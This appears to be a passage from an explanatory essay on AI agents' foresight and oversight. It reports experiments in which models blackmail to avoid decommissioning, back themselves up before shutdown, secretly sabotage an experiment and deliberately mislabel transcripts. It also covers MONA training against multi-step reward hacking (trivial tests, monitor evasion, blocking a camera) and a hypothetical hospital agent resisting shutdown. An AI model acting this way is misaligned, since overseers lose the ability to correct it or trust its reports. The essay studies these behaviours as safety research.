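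After this last kind of training, a model in the blackmail scenario considered five options and chose to accept its decommissioning. It still predicted that it would lose the ability to pursue its goal, but it now also considered the engineer's privacy, the managers' right to change direction and the precedent that blackmail would set. The retraining seems to have changed how the model judged the outcome but not its forecast of the shutdown.

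However, a perfect score can be misleading if a model was trained on scenarios structured like the test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The results for Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence because Anthropic did not train them this way. But models from after mid-2025 may have been trained on descriptions of the test scenario. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training predated the scenario's publication.

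Lynch and colleagues tested 14 recent models from six companies in new scenarios and still found failures. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator asked it to wind up its work, the model wrote "First, I need to back myself up" and copied its memory files to a public site. This is the behaviour Omohundro described, but the example is a single transcript and doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

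In another scenario, an AI had already objected to an experiment on a model and was then asked to help with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs, but many intervened without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs.

The clearest evidence about foresight comes from a simpler experiment. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to support mass surveillance. The model had to label whether the AI had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. The researchers changed only what the prompt said about how developers would use the label:

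| Stated use of the label | Claude Mythos Preview, wrong labels | Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label would help train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label would help train future models not to refuse | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were identical, so the predicted consequence must have caused much of the difference. Some models wrote that an accurate label would teach future models to obey harmful orders. They used foresight to protect behaviour they considered ethical, against their overseers' instructions.

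A stricter definition of the labels cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a valid label, which Anthropic's rules for Claude permit. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases when it had an explicit option to decline. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the first condition, between 1% and 14%, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly. They had also searched for scenarios that cause trouble, so these rates are unsuitable for ranking models or estimating everyday risk.

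### MONA: training with a short horizon

If a long horizon gives an agent reasons to work against its overseers, developers could shorten that horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method developed at Google DeepMind that does this without making the agent useless at long tasks. In this method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns from one step at a time, and an overseer (a person or another model) judges how useful each step will be later.

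Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits the action at step $i$ with its own reward and those that follow:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

$T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Under MONA, the action gets credit only for its immediate reward, $r_i^I$, and the overseer's approval, $r_i^A$. The approval must come from the overseer's own prediction and may not depend on what happens after the action.

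Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but doesn't notice whether they are too easy. With invented numbers and no discount, the first step gets this credit:

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
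| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards writing trivial tests because its program will then pass them. MONA removes this incentive, even though the overseer never detected the trick. The agent may still be able to predict that trivial tests would help it later, but training doesn't reward it for acting on that prediction.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this claim. When a MONA agent chooses an action, its training objective gives it an incentive to influence the current state and rewards, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now.

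### Three test environments

In the first environment, the programming task, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers had told to program badly so that it had room to improve. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back training carried those rewards to earlier steps.

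In the second experiment, the same model assessed fictional loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, while hardly ever triggering the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA agent's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as an agent could without knowing nationality.

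The third was a small grid on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect two rewards. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. In a version with a neural network, agents learned to block the camera in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

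These experiments show that the training signal matters, but the researchers designed all three environments to contain a multi-step trick. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they don't show how well MONA would work on a task with hundreds of steps, where an overseer has to judge each one.

### What MONA loses and what it depends on

If an overseer doesn't see the point of a strategy, a MONA agent can't learn it from its success alone. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Overseers would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would be unlikely to produce it. The restriction blocks plans that people don't understand, whether they are brilliant or harmful. The researchers did not recommend MONA for current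 systems because the harm those systems could do is limited.

How much performance a MONA agent loses depends on the overseer's approval. If the approval perfectly predicts each action's value under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it predicts each action's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the grid, noisier approval made the agent less reliable, so it needed a longer horizon to perform well, but a longer horizon also made the camera trick more likely.

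Basing approval on outcomes can undo the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the final decision and used the result as approval for the first step. The agent again learned to let nationality affect the decision. They warn that simulated outcomes can cause the same problem, because rewarding a plan for its results in a perfect simulator creates incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

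MONA conflicts with the hindsight training by Liang and colleagues, which relied on simulated outcomes. Hindsight training exposes a single misleading answer, which MONA can't prevent because the overseer approves it on the spot. But hindsight training would reinforce a long plan that produces a good-looking result, and MONA removes the reward for such a plan. A developer worried about both problems would need short steps and an overseer who is hard to fool.

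Steps also need to be short because MONA doesn't prevent harm within a single step. If the disk agent can delete the contracts with one command, a short horizon won't prevent that. MONA also removes only the incentives that training creates. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's blackmail mainly to expectations from its initial training on text and to gaps in its safety training, so MONA alone would probably not have prevented it.

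There has been little follow-up work. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the grid's perfect overseer with trained classifiers, which are closer to what a developer would have. The classifiers estimated how likely each action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to the trick, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. The best version never used the trick, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The agent may have learned too little to do either the task or the trick, so the result doesn't establish that learned approval is safe.

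### Can foresight serve only to avoid harm?

The argument for separating the two uses is that predicting an outcome is different from choosing it. An agent that predicts its own shutdown resists only if its evaluator ranks staying on above being shut down. Designers can therefore keep the forecast and change how the system uses it, for example with a forecaster that has no goals or a guardrail that can only reject actions. Claude's retraining is encouraging because the model foresaw the same shutdown and accepted it. Limiting foresight would also remove protection, since an agent that looks only one step ahead can't predict that upgrading Python will break another program next week.

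The opposing case is that nobody can restrict what a forecast is useful for, as Winfield's "dark side" robots showed. More troubling, the goal of avoiding harm can itself give an agent reasons to resist its overseers. Suppose an agent protects a hospital's computers and predicts a 2% chance of a serious breach this year if it stays on and 10% if its operators switch it off. If its task is to minimise breaches, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The models that mislabelled transcripts apparently reasoned the same way, giving false answers because they expected honest ones to cause harm.

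The hospital example suggests distinguishing two uses of foresight. An agent can use it to check whether its own next action would cause harm, and can always decline to act as a safe default. Accepting a shutdown then passes the check, whatever happens afterwards. The agent can also use foresight to make the future as harmless as possible, which gives it a reason to care who controls that future. Winfield's first robots illustrate both uses. The engine that vetoed dangerous moves gave the robot no reason to interfere with anyone, but the rescue rule sent it into a person's path.

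The narrower use, in which an agent only vetoes its own actions, seems achievable and is the safer one to build first. However, such an agent will stand by while someone else walks into the hole. It also needs a task, so its planner can still exploit gaps in the harm check. The check protects the operators' control only if its definition of harm includes deceiving them or stopping them from switching the agent off, even when the agent correctly predicts that doing so would prevent an accident.
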